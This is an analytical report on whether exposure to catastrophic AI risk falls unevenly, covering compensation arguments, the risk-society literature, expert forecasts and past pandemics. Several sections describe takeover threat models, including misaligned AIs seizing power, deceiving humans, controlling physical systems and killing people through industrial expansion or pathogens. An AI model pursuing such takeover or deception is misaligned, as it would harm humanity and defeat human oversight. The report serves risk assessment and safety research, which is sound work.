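# Whether Exposure to Catastrophic AI Risk Is Unevenly Distributed

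## The claim that everyone is exposed, and how exposure is measured

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people. Researchers worry about epidemics of engineered germs, wars that AI starts or makes worse, power grid failures, and a takeover, in which AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals seize effectively all power. If the technology goes well, it could also bring its owners very large profits, usually called the windfall. One argument for sharing the windfall widely is that people everywhere have a claim on it because they may die if advanced AI goes wrong, even though only a few companies and governments decide to build it.

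The argument depends on a factual premise about who is at risk. Everyone can be at risk without being equally at risk. A nurse in a crowded hospital and a shepherd on a remote island could both die from an engineered virus, but their chances of dying from it may differ greatly.

### From shared risk to shared benefits

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, gave the argument in a form that is easy to examine. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence, meaning general AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability, is coming, and ask what good policy would then look like. They try to stay neutral between moral and political outlooks by asking which way the prospect should shift a person's views, whatever those views are now. Their conclusion about sharing is therefore conditional, applying to anyone who gives fairness some weight.

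The authors argue that building superintelligence carries some risk of destroying humanity, and that this risk falls on all humans, including those who take no part in the project and never agreed to it. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would still "receive her share of the risk", so fairness entitles her to a "commensurate portion of the benefits" should the project succeed. The authors call such risks "risk externalities", after the economic term for a cost that one party's activity puts on outsiders.

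They generalize the point into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity. The compensation is for the risk itself, whether or not harm follows, whereas courts usually award damages only after an injury. Bostrom and colleagues think such compensation matters most where payment afterwards would fail because the victim is dead or the party at fault has too little money or insurance. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or collect. They caution in a footnote that making innovators pay for the risks they impose on others, without crediting them for the benefits others get from their work, could create worse incentives than ignoring both.

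The policy goal that Bostrom and colleagues draw from this, "universal benefit", is looser than their example. Everybody alive at the transition to superintelligence should get "some share" of the benefit, and any positive amount would satisfy that. A "commensurate" benefit would have to be in proportion to the risk, so it would matter whether the girl's risk is the same as that of a programmer in San Francisco. Bostrom and colleagues assert that the risk falls on everyone but do not ask whether it falls equally. The question hardly arises for extinction, the main outcome in this passage. But they also discuss reckless races between AI developers and weapons that become cheap to build once superintelligence has invented them, and either could cause a disaster with many survivors.

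Unequal risk is a problem for their compensation argument, but they give two other reasons for sharing that hold however the danger is distributed. They argue that most people would gain from an insurance-like scheme that spreads the proceeds, because nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI. They also calculate that a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size could give every person $40,000 a year using 5 percent of its output.

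### The parts of a person's exposure

Disaster researchers usually break risk into factors. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on a United Nations site about disaster risk, gives the standard formula, in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Because the factors are multiplied, the risk is zero if any of them is zero, as when a cyclone passes over an empty stretch of ocean and no one is exposed.

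A hazard here is a harmful event that AI could cause or worsen. *Exposure* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines exposure as the situation of people and assets located in hazard-prone areas, so it depends mostly on location. When Bostrom and colleagues write that all humans would be exposed, they use the word more widely to mean that all humans might come to harm. This report uses *exposure* in that wider sense, for a person's total chance of death or comparable loss from an AI catastrophe, and uses *reach* for whether a hazard, once it happens, extends to where a given person is.

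Vulnerability comes between the two, and is the chance that a hazard kills or ruins a person if it reaches them. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) counts physical, social, economic and environmental conditions among its causes, so it depends on a person's income and the competence of their government as well as their health. In an engineered epidemic, reach is whether the virus gets to the girl's village, and vulnerability is her chance of dying once it does. That chance depends on things like whether there is a clinic with oxygen.

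Some researchers have applied these distinctions to threats against humanity as a whole. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas criticize the field for dwelling on explosive events that would kill everyone at once and neglecting the weaknesses within human systems that make people more likely to succumb. They are concerned with the survival of the species, but the same distinctions apply to a single person.

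For a single person, though, it matters a great deal whether anyone survives. An extinction-level outcome kills all humans, or so nearly all that no one's position protects them. A partial catastrophe kills or ruins very many people but leaves many others alive. A person's exposure over some fixed period is then:

exposure = P(extinction) + Σ [ P(event) × P(this person dies, given the event) ]

Here P means "the probability of", "extinction" covers every extinction-level outcome, and Σ means adding up the bracketed product for each partial catastrophe that AI might cause. P(event) measures the hazard. A person's chance of dying in the event is the chance that it reaches them multiplied by their vulnerability.

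The extinction term is the same for the girl, the programmer and a billionaire with a bunker. P(event) is also the same for everyone, since a given war either breaks out or does not. Only the last factor, a person's chance of dying once the event has happened, can differ much between people. When we subtract one person's exposure from another's, P(extinction) cancels, so any gap between them comes entirely from partial catastrophes.

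A large P(extinction) shared by two people moves the ratio of their exposures closer to one but doesn't change the difference between them. People who agree on every probability may therefore still disagree about whether exposure is "roughly equal", because some are thinking of the ratio and others of the difference. Across a population of millions, a difference that is small compared with the risk of extinction can still mean many deaths.

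The formula treats the partial catastrophes as mutually exclusive. If a person could die in either of two of them, adding the products counts the overlap twice, but the error is small as long as the probabilities are small. The formula also counts only deaths. Including ruin requires replacing "dies" with "dies or suffers a comparable loss" throughout.

### Two thresholds for "catastrophe"

Expert surveys provide probabilities of catastrophe, but their definitions of catastrophe differ. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of that period. With roughly 8 billion people alive, that is more than 800 million deaths.

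Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. They counted a harm as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

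The two surveys' death thresholds for a catastrophe differ by a factor of about 800, and their estimates differ accordingly. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues polled gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards, whereas LEAP's median expert gave its catastrophe a 1 percent chance by 2030 even with rapid AI progress. Both surveys also use a figure of $100 billion, but LEAP uses it, as an alternative to 50 deaths, to define a "major harm event", a lesser category than catastrophe.

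The threshold also affects how unequal the risk looks. A disaster that kills 1 million people kills about one person in 8,000, and who dies depends almost entirely on where it strikes and who is unprepared. A disaster above LEAP's threshold could kill anywhere from just over 10 percent of humanity to everyone. Its probability therefore includes both outcomes in which a person's circumstances could save them and outcomes in which they could not, and it must be divided between the two before it can be used in the formula.

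A financial threshold also tends to pick up disasters in rich places, including some that kill hardly anyone, because losses reach $100 billion more easily where property is expensive. Taken literally, equating $100 billion with 1 million deaths values each death at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent slide into authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

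The experts in their study judged that AI users and other affected people were the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies had the most responsibility for addressing the risks. This supports the complaint behind the Risk Compensation Principle that the people who bear the risk mostly don't control it. But these categories are based on people's roles in relation to AI, and "affected people" could include nearly everyone, so they are little help in comparing a villager in Azerbaijan with a programmer in California.

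### The older dispute over smog

Sociologists were debating whether modern dangers expose rich and poor equally long before anyone asked this about superintelligence. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) started the debate in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*. He proposed that rich societies were moving from conflicts over who gets the goods to conflicts over who gets the dangers that industry produces along with them, such as radioactivity and toxins in food. His slogan "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic" expressed his view that these dangers were distributed differently from wealth.

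Beck had two mechanisms in mind. First, pollutants travel through air, water and food chains, so individuals find it harder to avoid them as they accumulate. A well-informed shopper can avoid some contaminated foods, but all social classes draw on the same water supply. Second, dangers also harm the people who profit from them, which Beck called the boomerang effect. A farmer who relies on heavy doses of chemicals eventually damages his own soil. The extreme case was a nuclear world war, which would destroy the aggressor as well.

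Beck did not claim that all risks were already equal. A page before the slogan, he wrote that "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom", and he noted that cheap housing sits beside factories and that people with more income, power or education can make themselves safer. He was also scathing about averages. When a German expert council reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", he replied that if two men have two apples and one eats both, they have eaten one each on average. His warning applies fairly well to the statement that all humans would be exposed to AI risk.

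His critics thought he had conceded too little. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, argued that affluent people can still pay to escape danger, and gave the example of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where poor residents, most of them African American, had no transport out of the city. A hurricane is an odd counterexample to a theory about dangers that industry creates, but a car and money for a hotel would be just as useful in a radiation leak. Mythen also cited an earlier critic who had answered the slogan by arguing that smog is as hierarchical as poverty so long as some places have less of it than others.

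Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, traced the disagreement to Beck's "undifferentiated, catastrophic account of risk", which allowed Beck to set class aside. Curran argued that when damage comes in degrees, relative wealth decides who suffers less of it. The better-off take the safer positions and leave the more dangerous ones to everyone else, so class matters more as risks multiply.

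Put in terms of the formula, Beck's reasoning suits the extinction term and Curran's suits the sum over partial catastrophes. They can both be right, and then what matters is how much of the total risk lies in each. (Whether a nuclear war really belongs with extinction, as Beck assumed, is an open question too.)

Curran (2021), in *Risk Mismatches and Inequalities*, later gave the name "risk mismatch" to a difference between a group's share of the benefits from a risky activity and its share of the damage. His main case is oil and gas. In Canada in 2011, mining, quarrying, oil and gas together provided 1.1 percent of jobs but employed 7.1 percent of workers in the top 1 percent of incomes, while the damage from climate change falls on people far outside the industry. Bostrom and colleagues, in wanting a "commensurate portion" for the girl in Azerbaijan, are in effect demanding that AI produce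 no such mismatch. Curran admits that dangers lack a common unit like the one money provides for goods. The chance of death can serve as one, but it leaves out much of the harm that does not kill.

### Critics of the debate on AI risk

Others have since raised similar objections about AI. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute's "AI Lexicon", Singh and Vale argue that discussion of existential risk neglects "unequal exposures and vulnerabilities between the North and South". In their view, whether a risk is existential depends on more than the hazard, because one society can survive a shock that would ruin another.

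Singh and Vale give military, economic and environmental examples of present dangers. A United Nations panel reported the use of autonomous weapons against retreating forces in Libya. Chatbots threaten call-center work in countries such as the Philippines, where a lost job may leave a family with no income and no safety net. Mining for AI hardware and dumping electronic waste do much of their damage in poorer countries. Singh and Vale also say that these dangers are as large as the predicted ones, but their examples don't establish this, because none comes near the death toll of even a partial catastrophe. The examples better support a narrower point, that poor countries have less to fall back on in a shock. That would make them more vulnerable to many hazards, though perhaps not all.

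Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, asks of catastrophic risks in general, "Who is more or less affected by a given risk?" Her example is climate change. The United States produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and Africa about 3 percent, yet poorer countries tend to be more vulnerable to the effects and have less money to adapt. Exposure is also uneven within rich countries. During the California wildfires of 2018 to 2020, private firefighters protected the homes of the very wealthy, while the public crews included prison inmates. Jones objects to writers on catastrophic risk who describe climate change as the sum of everyone's small choices, because this hides differences in who causes the harm and who suffers it.

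Climate change is a favorable case for Jones because it does its damage gradually, and researchers can already observe who is suffering. No one has observed an AI catastrophe, so any estimate of who would survive one has to rely on knowledge of epidemics, wars and blackouts. Jones names AI, along with nuclear weapons, biological threats and volcanoes, as an area where research on justice and catastrophic risk is particularly needed.

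## How much of the risk is extinction and how much could spare some people

How much people's exposure differs depends mainly on how much of the expected death toll comes from extinction. The expected death toll is the sum of each outcome's deaths multiplied by its probability. Suppose a woman's money or location makes her half as likely as the average person to die in a partial catastrophe. Her total exposure is 95 percent of the average if extinction accounts for nine tenths of the expected deaths, and 55 percent if it accounts for one tenth.

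No one can measure how much of the catastrophic risk from AI is a risk of extinction. Some estimates put it at roughly half and others at nearly all, and much of the disagreement is about what an AI would do with the planet after taking control.

### The case that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think nearly all of the danger is extinction. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*). They don't mean the title as a certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, compares it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. They still think AI is "overwhelmingly more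 likely" to kill everyone than to keep anyone alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal of its own, which would not require it to hate anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *The problem* (2025), an essay from MIRI, argues that although no one can predict what a superintelligence would want, most of the goals it might have would lead to a world in which humans can't live.

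If an AI made the whole planet uninhabitable, the differences between people that affect who survives a war or an epidemic would no longer matter. Forecasters often object that many people live in places too remote and harsh for an attacker to bother with. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that such people might outlive a nuclear or biological strike, but replies that an expanding machine civilization "isn't confined to a blast radius". An AI might cover the land with factories and data centers whose waste heat scorches it, or capture all of the sun's energy. People in remote places would then die too, though perhaps a little later.

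This argument holds only if the AI wins uncontested control and cares about nothing that involves living humans. AISafety.info concedes that people could survive if someone stopped the AI partway, or if it cared about them even a little. A takeover stopped partway could still kill a great many people, which would be a partial catastrophe.

Some routes to extinction don't start with an AI's own goals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events that kill all or almost all humans by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. These categories cover every case, so humanity has to avoid all of them. The paper gives a story for each but doesn't estimate probabilities. In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots take over the economy, solar panels become more profitable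 than crops, and people starve. In the story about states, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically, and one border violation leads to another until the whole world is at war.

In several of these stories, some people last longer than others. As the robot economy grows, only the few humans who own robots still matter economically. A robotics company at war with governments releases lethal germs and keeps a vaccine for its own employees. In the story where the AI itself intends to kill, people who side with two AI systems win a global war against those who refuse, and live pleasantly until the systems no longer need them.

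Critch and Tsimerman class all of these as omnicide because almost everyone is dead at the end. But the vaccine story ends with the deaths of "most humans" and leaves out what happens to the employees. If they live, the event is a partial catastrophe, and an extremely unequal one. The people who sided with the AIs were also much safer than everyone else until the final extermination. In both stories, exposure is equal only if the safer group dies too, and extremely unequal otherwise.

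### Whether weapons could reach everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, studied whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for scenarios that would prove them wrong, in which an AI used nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate.

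The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear states have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all of the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. If this finding is right, some people would survive a nuclear war, and Beck was wrong to treat it as the extreme case of a danger that spares nobody.

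The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. It judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to infect them despite their isolation or kill them by other means. The team could not determine whether this was likely to succeed, but did not rule it out.

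The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Extra carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, since people could move toward the poles. But factories can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Dispersal would not protect people, because everyone shares the same atmosphere. RAND's full report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls this "a true extinction threat" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025), though the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

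The team concluded that in all of these scenarios the AI would need the goal of extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive humans, and the ability to keep running without them. This last requirement may determine whether a catastrophe kills everyone or leaves survivors. If a pandemic killed the people who operate power stations and data centers, the AI would probably shut down before it could hunt for survivors. AI Impacts, a research group, likewise points out that an AI that kills everyone before it can run its own supply chain risks destroying itself. An attempt made before robots can run the economy is therefore more likely to leave survivors than one made afterwards.

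The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND's study measured the wrong thing, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. German bombers killed about 1,150 people when they destroyed the center of Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control by forcing a surrender could cause extinction later, by any means and over any period.

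This is a good objection to the claim that AI would find it hard to wipe out humanity, but a ruler able to exterminate a population still needs a reason to do it. The objection also doesn't affect RAND's findings about an attacker who has not yet won, whether an AI or a terrorist using AI. Dispersal gives people some protection against such an attacker, but very little against an AI that already controls the planet.

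### Who the last 800,000 would be

To show how resilient the species is, Vermeer imagines a pathogen that kills 99.99 percent of people. That would leave 800,000 survivors out of 8 billion, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The average person would still almost certainly die. Whether such a pathogen makes exposure unequal depends on why those particular people survive.

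Suppose a pathogen infects everyone and kills all but the one person in 10,000 who happens to be able to resist it. The survivors would be scattered more or less at random. A city of 10 million would have about 1,000 of them, and a village of 500 would probably have none. Neither wealth nor a good hospital would have made much difference, so this counts as extinction when comparing people's exposure, even though about 800,000 people would still be alive.

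Now suppose the pathogen kills everyone it infects but never reaches one person in 10,000. The death toll is the same, but exposure would be about as unequal as it can get. Distance or isolation would have protected all the survivors, such as islanders or the occupants of a sealed shelter, and anyone who could have joined them would have lived.

When some people escape infection and others survive it, isolation quickly becomes the main reason for survival. If the pathogen misses only 1 percent of humanity and kills 99.99 percent of everyone else, 80 million people escape infection and about 800,000 survive it, so isolation accounts for 99 percent of the survivors. When a disease is this lethal, small differences in how many people it infects matter more than large differences in medical care.

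People who survive the initial event may still die in a later one. According to the passages in The Sociable, the RAND team warned that a small group of survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The team also noted that an attacker could combine a less lethal pathogen with nuclear strikes on the remaining population centers, which could make a large, well-organized refuge a more dangerous place than a small one.

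### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with effectively all power and no reason to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone. But he finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly have that result. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, human extinction is about 25 percent likely and the expected share of living people who die is about 50 percent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but they are still useful because they divide the deaths by cause.

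Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate. AIs that are building as fast as they can might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks sparing humans would probably delay such AIs by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A very weak motive to keep people alive could be enough. An AI might acquire such a motive in training, or from trade, if other civilizations that care about humans offered something in return for keeping them alive. Some of this trade would be "acausal", meaning a bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict what the other would do.

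He then estimates an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a weak motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that a weak motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never get around to acting on such a small priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 percent chance that people are spared. He raises this slightly because some AIs might have a much stronger motive, and others might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15 percent chance of extinction.

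People could also die during the takeover. Mass killing might help the AIs win or keep power, and failed attempts along the way could kill many. Greenblatt thinks the toll could be most of humanity or almost no one, and that weaker AIs would kill more people because they would find it harder to win without killing. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Finally, some AIs might want to kill humans, or change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, because of preferences about humans that they picked up in training. He gives this an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of causing extinction.

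The three chances of extinction, 15, 5 and 4 percent, add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 26 percent (0.75 × 0.35). The expected death toll is therefore just over 50 percent of people, and extinction accounts for about half of it.

A considerable part of the other half, the non-extinction risk, might also be shared fairly equally. Income and location could matter a great deal in a pandemic or a war that AIs start in order to win. But if the AIs destroy the biosphere through industrial expansion and keep some humans alive in shelters, as Greenblatt thinks they might, then the AIs decide who lives, and there is no obvious reason why they would choose the rich or the remote. On his figures, the fighting contributes roughly 20 percentage points of the non-extinction deaths and industrial expansion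 roughly 14.

But he defines extinction to include any takeover that leads to the death of every human within 300 years. If extinction took most of that time, many people now alive could die of old age first, and someone in a better position might gain decades of life.

The estimate depends heavily on whether a weak motive to spare humans would save anyone. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of his budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might always prefer one more galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a motive strong enough that the AI would actually give up a billionth of its resources. He argued that people have such motives, since even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on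 Earth to gain a galaxy. Another reader answered that this generalized from a single example, and that minds developed under other conditions will probably want other things.

In a later comment under the same post, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35 percent, and of the chance of something effectively like extinction to 25 percent. If the second figure also refers to industrial expansion, and the other causes stay as they were, the total chance of extinction after a takeover rises to about a third. He also said that about 60 percent of his case for a weak motive came from trade and 40 percent from the AI's own preferences, so much of the hope in his estimate depends on trade with civilizations that no one has observed.

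### Whether there is much between a few deaths and extinction

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt that intermediate outcomes are unlikely. He gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent.

These are overall chances, whereas Greenblatt's assume that a takeover has happened. The two estimates can be compared because Levin also says that a takeover would kill 89 percent of people in expectation. That figure fits Levin's other numbers if the 29 and 8 percent together cover all takeovers and the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89 percent. On that reading, 78 percent of takeovers end in extinction or close to it, compared with Greenblatt's original 25 percent.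 Such outcomes account for almost nine tenths of all expected deaths, so Levin's estimates imply that people are almost equally exposed.

His main argument is that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back desperately, so either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He sees few stable situations in which an AI has killed billions and leaves the rest alone. But the Dutch surrender in 1940 shows that people sometimes stop fighting after very small losses. And if humans were too weak to threaten the AI by the time the oceans boiled, it would not need to exterminate them for safety. The argument works best for an AI only slightly stronger than humanity, because resistance could still threaten it. But humans are also most likely to stop such an AI partway, leaving many people dead and many alive.

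Levin also argues that defenses tend to hold until they fail completely. Hospitals and drug factories keep deaths in an epidemic low, but once patients overwhelm them, the death rate can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then the massacres begin. This is true of a single hospital system or army, but the world has many of each, and they need not fail together. If half of the world's health systems collapsed and half held, the global toll would fall in the middle, and a person's chance of survival would depend on which country she lived in. Even a disease whose death rate rose tenfold, from 2 percent with care to 20 percent without it, would leave most patients alive.

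He compares the possibilities to airliner crashes. Most accidents kill no one, he writes, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. Few kill a proportion like 35 or 50 percent, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill about half of the passengers. He thinks that only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would likewise kill about half of humanity. But passengers all hit the ground together, whereas wars and epidemics affect some countries much more than others. A change to the atmosphere would affect every country. The comparison therefore fits an AI that remakes the planet, and RAND's greenhouse gases, but it fits most attacks poorly.

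Finally, Levin argues that AIs may not behave rationally. When today's systems defy humans, it is usually because they are hallucinating or have adopted a malicious persona. He concludes that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone, even if doing so greatly harmed or endangered it, without calculating how few resources it would need to keep humans alive. This weakens Greenblatt's case for survival, but an erratic AI would also be less likely to carry out the long, hidden campaign that RAND thought necessary to kill everyone in isolated communities.

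Levin is more persuasive about what happens once an AI controls the planet than about the struggle beforehand. He gives 8 percent to outcomes between his lowest and highest categories, which seems low because AI could cause wars and epidemics during that struggle without ever taking over. His lowest category, at 63 percent, covers the deaths of up to one percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, so it would include an epidemic that killed 50 million. Such an event adds little to the average person's exposure, but some groups could suffer most of the deaths.

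### Forecasts of catastrophe and forecasts of extinction

Estimates by well-known people in AI often concern a vaguer outcome than extinction, so they don't show how much of the risk is extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected recent figures for "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, including about 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called all such numbers wild guesses. Some people use the term to mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control, which many people might live through.

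Recent expert surveys define their terms better but don't separate extinction from lesser disasters. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the highest level of severity was "catastrophic", which covers both the death of 1 million people and the death of everyone.

In its ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe by its much higher threshold of 10 percent of humanity. They gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress, rising to 2 and 10 percent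 by 2100.

How much a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe endangers each person depends on how many people it would kill. If it always killed everyone, each person would face the same 10 percent chance of dying in it. If it always killed just over a tenth of humanity, the average chance would be about 1 percent, and it could differ greatly from one person to another. LEAP's respondents disagreed about how bad things would get. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures before any event reached the threshold. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the panel thought limited disasters were far more likely than enormous ones.

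An older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected separate forecasts for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported the medians for AI. The tournament used the same definition of catastrophe as LEAP and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left, so RAND's imaginary pathogen, with its 800,000 survivors, would not count as extinction. The last column divides the median chance of extinction by the median chance of catastrophe. This ratio is only a rough guide, since the two medians may come from different people.

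| Group and date | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, especially in the near future. Extinction could still account for most of the expected deaths, because it would kill so many more people. The experts' figures for 2100 imply a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe short of extinction. If such catastrophes killed 10 percent of humanity on average, extinction would account for 77 percent of the expected deaths. If they killed half, it would account for 40 percent. So even when forecasters think extinction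 is fairly unlikely, their estimates can imply that everyone shares much of the danger equally.

These forecasts date from 2022, and AI has since advanced much faster than the forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This suggests the forecasts of risk may also be too low. But the forecasters who did best on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about long-run risks than the others, so short-run accuracy doesn't show whose view of extinction to trust.

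Some participants re-estimated the probability of extinction assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 2 to 6 percent, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. Hadshar gives no matching figures for catastrophe, so it's unclear whether faster progress makes extinction a larger part of the risk or makes every kind of AI disaster more likely.

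## Epidemics: income, state capacity and occupation

AI could make epidemics more likely by teaching people with little training to make a dangerous virus, or by helping trained biologists make a worse one. RAND's researchers considered a more extreme hazard, an AI that spreads pathogens to kill everyone. An epidemic that a person starts with an AI's help is more likely to leave survivors.

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, while the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people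 with chatbots completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without, but people with chatbots got further through almost every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but their data are compatible with anything from a modest decline to a 2.6-fold increase.

That result is mildly reassuring about novices in the summer of 2025, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The trial also did not include trained biologists, and AI has improved a great deal since. In any case, inequality in exposure depends on who dies once a virus is spreading, and the evidence on that comes from past pandemics.

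### The influenza of 1918

Some social historians writing between 1970 and 1990 argued that the 1918 influenza was so contagious that it affected everybody equally. They pointed out that the King of Spain fell ill and that Prince Erik of Sweden died of it at 29 (Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg 2021, *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*). The virus reached nearly everywhere. About a third of the world's population fell ill (Hoffman 2011, *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923*), and as many as 50 to 100 million people died.

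But they died at very different rates. Historians usually count excess deaths, those above the number expected in a normal year, because doctors often attributed influenza deaths to other causes. In the estimates Hoffman gives, excess deaths were 0.2 percent of the population in Denmark and 4.39 percent in India, a 22-fold difference. Within British India they ranged from 2.1 percent in Burma to 7.8 percent in the Central Provinces and Berar. *A geographic analysis of population density thresholds in the influenza pandemic* puts India's death toll at over 15 million, the most of any country.

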